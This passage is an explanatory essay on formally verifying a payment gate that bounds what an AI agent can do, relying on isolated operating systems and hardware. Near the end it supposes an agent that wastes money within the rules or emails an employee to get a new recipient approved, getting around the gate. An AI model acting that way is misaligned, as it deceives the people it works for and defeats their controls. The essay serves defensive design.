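A developer who cannot verify a model may still be able to verify what the model can reach. Suppose an AI agent handles a company's payments by writing requests, and a small program, the gate, decides which of them go to the bank. The company wants

∀s ( the gate makes a payment after reading s ⇒ the recipient is on the approved list ∧ today's total is at most £1,000 ).

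Here s stands for any text. The model doesn't appear in the formula, so the model's size doesn't matter, and the proof remains valid if the company replaces the model or an attacker takes control of it. The proof requires a model of the computer that runs the gate, but not a world model of people. The gate is ordinary code, much smaller than the libraries that Claude verified.

The proof is useful only if the agent has no other route to the bank. The operating system has to keep the agent's program away from the bank's password and the gate's memory, and the processor has to enforce that separation. Both the operating system and the processor are targets for proofs. The seL4 kernel is designed to separate programs this way, and engineers have verified hardware designs for decades. Proofs like those for libsignal can protect the messages between the gate and the bank. Each proof depends on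 a model of the layer below it, and the bottom layer is a physical chip that can overheat or have a manufacturing fault.

Such a gate limits the damage an agent can do but doesn't make it good at its job. An agent that paid £1,000 to the wrong approved supplier every day would lose £365,000 a year without violating the formula. It could also email an employee and persuade them to add a new recipient to the list. That email wouldn't pass through the gate, and a formula that blocked only manipulative emails would need a definition of manipulation.

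Proofs give the strongest guarantees where a model acts through a narrow interface with a clear meaning, such as payments, file permissions or the movements of a machine. A company can narrow the interface further, for example by letting the model choose only from invoices that employees have already approved. That would stop the model from inventing payments, but employees would have to go back to reading the invoices themselves.
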